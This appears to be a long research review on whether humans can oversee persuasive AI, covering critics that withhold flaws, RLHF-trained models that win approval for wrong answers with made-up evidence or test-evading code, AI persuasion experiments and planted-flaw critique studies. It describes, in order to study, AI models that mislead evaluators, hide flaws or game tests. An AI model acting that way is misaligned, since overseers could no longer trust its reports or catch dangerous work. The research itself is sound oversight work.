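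Hummel and colleagues also predict which bad news stays hidden. In their model, a manager who only wants a high share price withholds extremely bad news but reveals moderately bad news, because investors would suspect something worse if the manager said nothing. When the interests of managers and investors are more or less aligned, the pattern reverses. They had not tested this on real companies. If it carries over to AI, a code reviewer that gains from approval would write a diligent-looking report that lists real flaws, such as clumsy variable names, but leaves out a security hole.

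A second adviser with the opposite interest can help. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a shrewd and well-informed decision-maker may not need competing advisers. For a naive or poorly informed one, competition isn't generally enough, but it can make up for the lack of knowledge and shrewdness if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as a requirement that at least one adviser wants the truth known, whatever it is.

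Suppose the first critic left 180 bad outputs unflagged: it recognised 120 as bad but withheld the warning, and it missed the other 60. A second critic gains from exposing these outputs. If it independently finds 80% of bad outputs, it catches 144 of the 180. If it is a copy of the first model with the same blind spots, it catches the 120 but none of the 60.

### Criticism in comparisons

When raters compare two answers, as they often do in RLHF, a warning about one is also a recommendation of the other, because "A is worse than B" and "B is better than A" are the same claim.

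Suppose a minor flaw counts as 1 point, a medium flaw as 2, a major flaw as 4 and a critical flaw as 8, in line with the grades Saunders and colleagues used. Answer A has two medium flaws, for a total of 4 points. Answer B has a critical flaw and a minor one, for a total of 9. An adviser that favours B reports both of A's flaws and, to seem balanced, B's minor one, but omits the critical flaw. The evaluator confirms all three reported flaws, counts 4 points against 1, and chooses the worse answer. Checking the critiques doesn't help, because they are all true. The evaluator would need a complete list of flaws for both answers, and no critic can easily prove that its list is complete.

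In one version of the sales game in Milgrom's paper, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, so the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer then assumes that everything else is no better than the weakest item presented. The same logic applies in reverse to a critic known to be hostile. If it has time to name three flaws in A and the third is a spelling mistake, the evaluator can infer that nothing else in A is worse than a spelling mistake, so criticism from a known opponent can be good news about the work. This inference fails if the critic overlooked something, or if the evaluator doesn't know which answer the critic favours.

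Comparisons can also involve questions that a list of flaws wouldn't settle. A comment under John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) gives the example of shopping for a fridge. A buyer can easily confirm that a fridge leaks, but nobody knows how to write a test for which fridge best serves the buyer's long-term values.

Much of this difficulty disappears when the two versions are nearly identical. If someone changes one line of a program, both versions share any flaws in the rest of it, and the evaluator only has to judge the effect of that change. Filan's remark that an AI's claim to have degraded the work may be easier to check applies well here, but much less well to the usual RLHF comparison between two answers written separately.

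### Rejecting work that lacks evidence

Leike's rule of throwing out code that depends on an unsupported claim removes most of the reward for silence. Even if nobody objects to an output, the evaluator approves it only when somebody shows that it works. A critic that hides a flaw therefore gains nothing unless the work also comes with misleading evidence that the evaluator accepts.

The drawback is that the evaluator rejects good work that nobody can show to be good. Suppose 60% of good outputs come with evidence that survives checking, and 2% of bad outputs get through with evidence that only looks sound. Out of 1,000 outputs, 700 of them good, the evaluator approves 6 bad ones and 420 good ones, and rejects the other 280 good ones. Almost 99% of the approved work is good, compared with 78% of the work that the half-silent critic let through.

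In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike calls this kind of loss an alignment tax, meaning what people give up to use AI in a way they can trust. They might have to run slower code that they can verify, or do the task themselves. Leike thinks even a large tax may be tolerable for AI that does alignment research, because it doesn't have to compete in the market with less careful systems. It is unclear how large the tax would be. Leike expected that if the problem were widespread, some of it would show up in the discriminator-critique gap, a measure of the flaws that a model can detect but doesn't report.

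In a forum discussion of the post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike gave another reason to accept the loss. He argued that accepting a bad proposal is much worse than missing a good one, because developers can make up for missed proposals by spending more on computing. In the example above, generating about 1,670 outputs instead of 1,000 would restore the number of approved good outputs to 700.

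This works only if the rejected work resembles the approved work. If AI can't supply evidence for its answers to the hardest questions, more answers to easier questions don't replace them. It also fails when good work is rare. If only one output in 1,000 is good, the same rule applied to 100,000 outputs would approve 60 good ones and about 2,000 bad ones. Only about 3% of the approved work would be good, and more computing wouldn't change that share.

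### Short and long evaluations

Participants in that discussion disagreed about how rare good work would be among proposals that look good. According to one comment, only a tiny fraction of all the ten-page documents that a reviewer would accept as a good plan for aligning AI would actually be good, because being good is a further, complicated requirement. In another comment's illustration, 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, so a system that selects only for looking promising has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking a correct one.

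One reply is that the same argument applies to people. Most of the persuasive documents a human could write are also wrong, yet people sometimes delegate research successfully. The reply recommends thinking about delegation to sociopathic humans instead of counting documents. That seems a better guide, since neither people nor AI systems pick documents at random. It matters more whether producing a convincing fake takes less effort than doing the work.

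Whether it is easier to fool a reviewer or to do good work may depend on how long the evaluation lasts. According to one comment, fooling the reviewer is "obviously easier" in short evaluations, but doing good work "rapidly becomes easier" in long ones where critics who know as much as the author point out holes, although this depends on the kind of work. The comment offers this as an intuition and cites no experiment.

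Another participant accepted that more time would help but doubted that it would help enough. The participant guessed that 2³⁰⁰ persuasive proposals might get through the quick checks used in training, 2²⁵⁰ might survive a day of thought by Paul Christiano, and 2¹⁵⁰ might survive five years. If 2¹⁰⁰ proposals are correct, even the five-year review would leave about a quadrillion persuasive proposals for every correct one. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a review can become vastly stricter and still be too weak against a system that selects proposals only for their ability to pass it.

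More time helps most with flaws the reviewer is able to see. If each hour of review had an independent 10% chance of exposing a flaw, the flaw would survive one hour 90% of the time and forty hours only 1.5% of the time. But the hours aren't independent if the reviewer doesn't know that a certain kind of attack exists. In that case, extra hours don't help unless a critic mentions the attack. So the critics in the argument for long evaluations matter at least as much as the extra time.

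Leike took a middle position. He thought the strong claim, that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones or at least avoid accepting any bad ones, was probably false. He was more optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

### Whether persuasion could outpace checking

Leike also argued in the discussion that even a correct human alignment proposal would be useless if nobody could evaluate such proposals, because its author couldn't convince anyone to adopt it. A commenter expects the opposite problem, saying the history of philosophy and cryptography shows that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. The commenter guesses that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning how to recognise a good encryption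 system, and nobody has proved that AES is secure.

The response was that recognising an attack on an encryption system is still easier than inventing one. Both points can be true, because people may need decades to learn which attacks to look for, and may confidently approve weak systems until then.

Wentworth makes a similar argument about ordinary shopping. Wentworth says that thorough research into a random object in Wentworth's house would usually reveal flaws that make life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get work with similarly unnoticed flaws. Christiano, as Wentworth understands it, thinks instead that checking solutions is generally easy. A commenter reported that looking into popular products mostly reveals clever features,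 not flaws. Even if Wentworth is right, an honest critic could help people notice the flaws they miss.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect the obstacle to grow. The paper, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without any intention to deceive. Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss, and as AI becomes more capable, its research may also become more complex, more plentiful and more reliant on arguments that people can't follow. Each round of training could then make AI more persuasive, and people would get better at checking its work only by finding better ways to establish the truth.

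Some of the errors they describe would still be easy to confirm. For instance, an AI might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so might not look for it, but would understand it immediately if a critic pointed it out.

Other errors can't be found by checking each part of the work separately. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI system is safe, and each would have a 50% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption about how AI systems work, they can all miss it much more often. Each paper may be correct given its stated uncertainty, so a critic that reviews them one by one could honestly report no flaws. Bowkis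 and colleagues add that existing forms of scalable oversight, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine such overlapping evidence.

How much this matters depends on the kind of work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods, and hopes that AI can do enough of it to help with the more conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that trial and error can correct mistakes about whether an AI is safe, because people might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

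Better critics could offset better persuasion, since developers can build both from the same models. But the argument for long evaluations depends on critics knowing as much as the author and reporting what they find. A critic that is a copy of the author may know as much but share the author's blind spots or its interest in approval. A longer review gives such a critic more time to find flaws but doesn't increase its incentive to report them.

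## Experiments in which AI wins approval for wrong answers

Experiments can partly answer whether people can keep up with a persuasive AI. Researchers use questions with known answers, so they can tell when someone approves a wrong one. They vary how they train the AI, or which answer it argues for, and count how often people misjudge the answers.

### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was the first systematic test of whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes more convincing. In earlier studies, researchers had trained or instructed models to mislead people. In this study, the researchers only rewarded two small models for output that people would probably approve of, then asked people to judge output from before and after that training.

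One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and wrote an argument for each choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people roughly a quarter of an hour to read. The other model wrote Python programs for difficult problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

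The researchers tried two rewards for the reading model, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
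| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The rate of false approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 points in programming. Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output overall, but the share of output that was correct barely changed. Evaluators judging models trained with the first reward were wrong 58.5% of the time on two-choice questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

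The evaluators worked at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on reading comprehension questions both times. They spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes.

The reading model invented evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument might start in favor of one answer and end in favor of the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent, the quotations seemed to fit, and the fallacies were harder to spot. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

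A pilot study found that evaluators write only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs also became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer small, separately named parts. One passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the problem's official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear layout made the error easy to find.

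In effect, the training moved failures away from the inputs that people try. A critic could help by naming an input on which the program fails, and other experiments test this remedy. An automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on the programs in this study. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

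There are reasons to be careful with these results. In the programming experiment, the reward was a stand-in for human ratings, although it agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other. In the reading experiment, the paper's summary of the training data lists the question and answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model had little chance of learning to answer better and could earn more reward mainly by arguing more convincingly. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and false approvals rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the rise, rather than further training itself.

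The researchers also didn't vary the three-minute time limit, which is too short for anyone to read the whole passage, so they didn't test whether longer evaluations would help.

### What people already know

Because RLHF changes many things about a model at once, researchers who want to compare arguments for true and false answers can instead assign an AI a side. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using an online quiz with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a participant who was paid for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or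 an AI and might not be helpful.

Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that. The figures for human persuaders, who had a financial incentive to persuade, were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude's lead over them was larger when it argued for wrong answers. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 was clearly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers.

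Much of the 43-point gap between Claude's two figures reflects what people knew beforehand, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the truth is more persuasive. Suppose 70 of 100 quiz takers would get a question right on their own, and an adviser wins over 30% of the people who disagree, whichever side the adviser takes. If the adviser argues for the right answer, 79 people choose it (the original 70 and 9 of the other 30). If the adviser argues for the wrong answer, 51 people choose it (the original 30 and 21 of the other 70). The gap is 28 points, even though the adviser is no more persuasive when arguing for the truth.

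The baseline is the people who worked alone, who got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, so its wrong arguments lowered accuracy by slightly more (15.1 percentage points) than its right ones raised it (12.2). These figures don't exactly match the compliance figures, although following a correct argument should mean answering correctly, so it is safer not to mix the two.

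However, Liu and colleagues point out that a baseline accuracy of 70% leaves more room for harm than for improvement. By the reasoning in the example, Claude won over about 41% of the people who would have been wrong on their own and about 22% of those who would have been right. Human persuaders won over 26% and 11%. By this measure, the truth still has some advantage. But people who know an answer are presumably surer of it than people who guess wrongly, and that alone could make them harder to persuade. Averages across different groups of people can't show whether this explains the difference.

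Liu and colleagues also looked at why Claude persuaded better than people did. Its contributions to each chat averaged 70 words, against 14 for human persuaders, and it used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". The more of these words a persuader used, the more often quiz takers complied. Such words can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude and was less persuasive.

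### When the truth has an advantage

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded what each person believed, and how confidently, before an AI tried to change their mind. In each of their four experiments, participants first answered two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The researchers had chosen difficult questions, and in the first two experiments participants got 49% right, about the same as guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 or another person in the fourth. The researchers told the adviser to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true.

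When people were unsure of an answer, the adviser was no more persuasive if it was telling the truth. The last question in the first experiment was one the participant had little confidence about, and the adviser always argued against the participant's answer. It persuaded people 82% of the time when its own answer was false and 76% of the time when it was true, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The second experiment also found no advantage for true answers on such questions.

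True answers did have an advantage among confident people. Using the conversations with AI advisers in all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a true answer was about 1 percentage point more persuasive than a false one for people who were 50% sure of their own answer, and about 17 points more persuasive for people who were 90% sure. Almost all of this increase came from people who had started out right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the adviser's estimated chance of talking them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who had started out wrong, the estimated chance of persuading them of the right answer fell only from 83% to 77%.

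Confidence protected true beliefs better than false ones, perhaps because people who are confidently right often have a reason for their answer. The protection was still weak, since the adviser could be expected to succeed 60% of the time even when a participant was 90% confident. Confidence is also not a good sign that someone is right. Participants gave only 21% of their answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

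Having to argue for a false answer may help expose it. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. Among those who never learned the right answers, true and false messages worked about equally well on the first four questions. In full conversations on those questions, the adviser won people over 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. This fits the idea that discussion gives people a chance to notice problems with a false answer, though the comparison isn't entirely clean because each participant's adviser was either right on all four questions or wrong on all four.

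In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the participant has to say when it was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it abandoned its position in 54% of the conversations, because anyone who counts back one day from day 10 can see the mistake. Across all the questions, AI advisers abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one.

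The truth advantage looks more fragile because some of it may come from the AI giving up instead of following its instructions. GPT-5 never gave up in its 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had removed the sourdough question before testing GPT-5, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes given up on the remaining questions too. When they left out the conversations in which the AI gave up, the overall advantage for the truth fell just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence remained. They warn that leaving these conversations out may exclude too much, since an AI may give up because a participant has argued well.

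In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% of the time with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Human advisers seemed to struggle most when arguing for a false answer they believed was false. GPT-5 had no comparable difficulty, but the experiment was too small to establish that the advantage of arguing for a true answer is smaller for AI than for people.

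These results conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than they appear to from the headline figures. The quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study knew more, since they got 70% right without help. False arguments will fail more often when people start with mostly correct beliefs, even if the arguments are just as well made. The compliance figures in that study also counted people who already agreed with the persuader, while Jones and colleagues concentrated on cases of disagreement. Money may have mattered too, because only Liu and colleagues paid people for correct answers.

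### Learning to distrust a bad adviser

People might also defend themselves by learning to ignore an adviser that is often wrong. Jones and colleagues mainly tested whether people do this. For the first four questions, some participants had an adviser that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. The fifth question measured how much the adviser still influenced them.

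In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 95% of people, and the one that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, participants never learned the right answers, and the same two advisers persuaded 90% and 89%.

The third experiment was a tougher test. The fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, whatever its record. In the full conversations, it talked people out of the right answer this often:

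| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Participants learned the right answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that the always-wrong adviser was more persuasive. Participants without feedback rated that adviser as less persuasive and more deceptive than the always-right one, but they weren't significantly less likely to follow its advice.

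Feedback taught people to tell the two advisers apart, but it also made the one with a good record more able to mislead them. Two thirds of the people who knew it had been right four times out of four then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. An AI that is honest whenever people can check it and dishonest when they can't would benefit from this kind of trust.

Even with feedback, participants sometimes noticed problems without fully acting on them. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, yet 61% still took its advice on the last question. They also rated it about equally likely that the adviser was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

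Liu and colleagues found somewhat more resistance. Quiz takers became less willing to follow Claude's wrong suggestions as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their willingness to follow its correct ones didn't change reliably. They followed 60.5% of Claude's suggestions after they had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer that it argued against, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of this may reflect that people who know more resist more often. But it also makes sense that people who know most of the answers can notice wrong advice on their own. Participants who were doing no better than chance had much less knowledge to check the advice against.

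### Checking an answer with an AI's explanation

In those experiments, researchers told the AI to argue for wrong answers. Commercial assistants are usually designed to give correct answers, and many provide explanations or sources so that people can check the answers. If explanations help people find errors, people should approve wrong answers less often.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could read the full article, a second saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw only an AI's explanation. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually asked that AI to justify the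 answer, though it sometimes disputed the answer instead.

Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, but the share of answers that people accepted was not. Since about 30% of the answers were wrong, it is possible to work out roughly which mistakes each group made:

| What people could see | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers approved (approx.) | Right answers rejected (approx.) |
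|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

The explanations hardly changed how many mistakes people made, but they did change the type of mistake. People with explanations almost never rejected a right answer, and they approved well over half of the wrong ones. A company that looked at overall accuracy but not at the type of mistake might well choose the explanations, since people with them also needed little more than half as long per answer as people with the article. The explanations would probably be a poor choice for training an AI on people's verdicts, because a model can learn to exploit false approvals.

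However, the group with explanations couldn't consult the article, so the experiment measured the effect of replacing the evidence with an explanation. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two documents with evidence, and some also saw a written explanation. People used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations had no significant effect on either figure.

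This result weighs against the more pessimistic ones. Nearly two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and many said that contradictions between the evidence and the AI's reasoning had made them suspicious. But participants who doubted the verdict could easily choose to "do more research" instead of using it, an option that a rater who has to approve or reject an answer doesn't have. Of the people who saw explanations, 55% to 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who saw none. Skipping documents did no measurable harm in this experiment, but it might when a flaw appears only in the part that people skip.

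A third study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), gave people suggestions on questions that were difficult for the AI. Online participants saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions that the AI had got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong.

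Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, but it is weaker evidence than the findings of Irons and colleagues. Where the AI was wrong, its suggestions didn't help much, but they didn't make people less accurate either, and many of those questions were hard for people anyway. The reports of how participants used the suggestions are more worrying. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right, and on tedious tasks some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

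The study also suggests a limit to what better habits could achieve. Across all the questions, the AI was wrong and unaided people were right in only 8.9% of cases. The AI got about 31% of the questions wrong, so even if people had overruled it every time they knew better, more than two thirds of its mistakes would have remained. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have caught more.

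### From quiz answers to finished work

Picking a wrong quiz answer is a smaller mistake than approving a dangerous program, and the people answering quizzes probably worked under worse conditions than a program's reviewer would. Most of these experiments allowed only a few minutes per question. Jones et al. and Liu et al. also barred participants from looking things up, which probably mattered a great deal. When an AI adviser had to defend a false answer, it made at least one false statement in 94% of the conversations, compared with 7% when its answer was true, so a reviewer with a search engine or a textbook would often have had something definite to refute.

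Other differences make real work harder to judge. A quiz taker knows that exactly one of two answers is right, but a reviewer must decide whether a single piece of work is good enough. Unlike a wrong quiz answer, a bad report may consist mostly of true statements, so an AI can defend it while telling the truth most of the time. People also tend to ask AI for help with things they don't already know, which makes them more like the unsure participants, for whom the truth had no advantage.

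The programming task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* comes closest to ordinary reviewing. The evaluators knew the programming language, could run the code and judged one complete program at a time. They had ten minutes for each program, which is short, though plenty of real code gets less. They approved 30% of the wrong programs before the model's RLHF training and 48% afterwards. The model was tiny by 2026 standards.

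It isn't clear how much expertise would help. Jones and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about physics, logic and probability. Those who claimed more knowledge answered more questions correctly at the start but were no harder to persuade. People who said they enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion better. Since only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", these results are weak evidence about specialists.

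Two-choice questions, like the comparisons in RLHF, blur the difference between praise and warnings. In the last question of the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the participant had already given the right answer, and the AI tried to convince them the answer was wrong. That amounts to a false alarm about good work, and without feedback it succeeded in 44% of the conversations, even though people had started out 95% sure. These experiments therefore count against trusting an AI's warnings about as much as against trusting its praise, at least when the warning is an argument that people can't look up or test.

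## Experiments with AI critiques and flaws planted on purpose

People struggle to judge an AI's arguments when they can't look anything up, but a critique of a program or a summary usually points to something they can read for themselves. To measure how much such critiques help, researchers need work whose flaws they already know. In ordinary AI output, researchers may overlook the same flaws that evaluators do, but they can avoid this problem by adding the flaws themselves.

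### How the method works

Leike described to Filan an experiment in which researchers show an evaluator either a piece of work or a copy with a subtle planted flaw, chosen at random, and ask whether it has a flaw. They give an AI's critiques to only some of the evaluators and compare the two groups to find out whether the critiques help.

In an invented example, 30% of evaluators who work alone report a flaw in the altered version and 10% report one in the original. With critiques, the figures are 60% and 25%. The critiques help, because the difference between the versions grows from 20 percentage points to 35. If the critiques had raised both figures by 30 points, evaluators would have been more suspicious but no better at telling the versions apart.

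The researchers only have to know that the change made the work worse. They don't need an expert to identify any flaws in the original, because both versions share them. Those shared flaws can't explain why people complain more about the altered version.

The lack of an answer key makes false alarms hard to count, because a complaint about the original work may be correct. *MMPCBench* (2026) looked for sound inputs to test critics on and found that some items labelled correct in earlier data sets contained ambiguities, contradictions or other defects. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which plants errors in research papers, therefore reports only how many of them AI reviewers find. So the method makes recall much easier to measure than precision, although someone would need to know the precision before trusting a warning.

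### When the altered version only seems worse

Filan was concerned that a planted flaw might only look like a flaw. For example, someone might try to break a program by deleting a check for negative numbers, without noticing that another part of the program makes the same check. The program would work as well as before, but a critic that reported the missing check would get credit for a false alarm.

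With code, the researchers can settle the matter by running both versions on a negative number, but with a research proposal they have to judge the stated reason themselves. An AI that plants flaws could learn to give reasons that people find convincing, and a critic that learned to repeat those reasons would score very well in the experiment. Leike's answer, that people can verify the reason, therefore works when the reason comes with a witness or something close to one. Otherwise it relies on the human judgement that the experiment was supposed to test.

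Careful verification also narrows the range of flaws that the experiment tests. If researchers discard every planted flaw they can't confirm, they keep only flaws that people can recognise once somebody points them out. A critic's score on those is weak evidence of how well it would find flaws that people wouldn't understand even with an explanation.

It also matters who plants the flaws. Leike wanted AI systems to plant them eventually, because their planted errors would resemble the errors AI really makes. But *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* warns that an AI may plant errors that other AIs easily notice, which would overstate how well reviewers catch the errors that matter to human experts.

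### Experts as the answer key

The main alternative is called sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts evaluate work with the AI's help, and experts then check their verdicts. Filan gave the example of people who know little law using an AI to answer legal questions. Saunders and colleagues credit the idea to a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. They say capable people with too little time can also take the place of the non-experts.

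Leike thought these experiments were interesting but had several doubts. Experts are sometimes wrong, and the two groups need some knowledge in common. In a preliminary experiment, Leike's team asked people who couldn't program to find problems in code with an assistant's help, but the participants didn't know what questions to ask. Alignment researchers also disagree with each other, there are few of them, and their time is expensive.

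Planted flaws avoid the need for experts to agree on a verdict, but the non-programmers would presumably have struggled just as much with a planted bug. Sandwiching also has an advantage Leike didn't mention, which is that the experts judge whole pieces of ordinary work and so can notice when an assisted evaluator rejects something good.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested AI critiques of summaries in 2022, with models that are primitive by current standards. Contractors read stories, encyclopedia pages and news articles, wrote questions about particular topics in them, and answered the questions in up to a paragraph. They also wrote critiques of answers. The researchers trained a language model to imitate the answers and critiques.

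In the main experiment, contractors listed as many flaws as they could find in an answer about a text of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. The model had written some of the answers, and people had written the others, either honestly or with a flaw deliberately made hard to spot. Contractors worked alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt with a click and edit. They had no time limit.

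Contractors who saw AI critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those who didn't. For the misleading answers, the person who had planted the flaw checked whether the contractors had found it. They found it 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them.

The same people judged whether each listed flaw was real. They accepted 73% of the flaws that contractors had listed alone and 71% of those listed with help from the AI's critiques, so the critiques hardly changed the share that was valid. But contractors listed more flaws with help, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per answer.

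Some of the model's critiques were correct but trivial. In one randomly chosen sample, a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights used "principals" instead of "principles". All five of the model's distinct critiques were about this word, and two proposed the wrong correction. A reader could check each critique in seconds, but none addressed whether the summary described Pompeo's views correctly.

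In a more useful sample, a summary said that Los Angeles was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots, and a critique pointed out that the article made no such claim. A contractor marked this critique as helpful but rejected another of the same summary, "This is inaccurate and should be omitted", which didn't identify what was inaccurate.

The study provides less evidence on whether critiques improve people's overall verdicts. With help, contractors found flaws in 78% of the model's answers instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower rating may be fairer, but misleading critiques of good answers could also have lowered it.

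In an earlier attempt to measure accuracy, contractors chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared each choice with the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Critiques by humans significantly improved the contractors' choices, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. Critiques may have had little room to help, since people could evaluate a summary by themselves in about ten minutes. The researchers dropped the experiment because it required too much labelling.

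### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't name

The discriminator-critique gap is the difference between how often a model can tell a flawed output from a sound one and how often its critiques identify the flaw.

In an invented example, researchers train a model to compare 100 pairs of programs, and it picks the program with the planted bug in 90 of them. When they ask it to criticise the 100 buggy programs, it names the planted bug in 60. Part of this 30-percentage-point gap is luck, because a model that detected nothing would still pick correctly in about half of the pairs. The model probably detected 80 bugs and guessed correctly on 10 of the remaining 20, which would mean it detected 20 bugs that it failed to name.

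A gap doesn't prove that a model is withholding anything, since the model may be unable to explain what it detects. Saunders and colleagues add that the model might mark an answer down without finding a flaw, because it recognises the writing style of a contractor whose answers are often poor.

They measured the gap indirectly. Their model wrote two answers to each question, and two methods were used to choose between them. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had flaws, and the second used people's ratings of how severe the model's critiques were. The first method chose better answers on summaries, where its lead was about the same for small and large models, and on the puzzles about satisfying a list of rules. The critiques did better on addition problems and multiple-choice reading questions. In those tasks an automatic program checked each critique, so the model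 could raise doubtful objections and any false ones would be discarded.

OpenAI concluded from the summaries that models can detect some problems that they "can't or don't articulate", and called reducing this gap an important priority. The gap did not shrink in larger models, so developers could not count on closing it by building better ones. This was worrying because people need critics most when the work comes from a capable model. Contractors found no flaws in more than 30% of the best model's answers, compared with less than 15% of the worst model's.

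Leike wanted a small gap for security reasons. If an AI hid malicious code in a program, another copy of the AI could presumably recognise the code. A small gap would suggest that the copy would also tell people about it.

This assumes that training a model to separate good work from bad brings out everything it knows. Leike thought it probably would, given enough data. If a single neuron (one of the simple units that make up the model) held the knowledge, each example could rule out about half of the remaining neurons, and about 30 examples would be enough to find the right one among a billion. Leike acknowledged that models don't really work like this.

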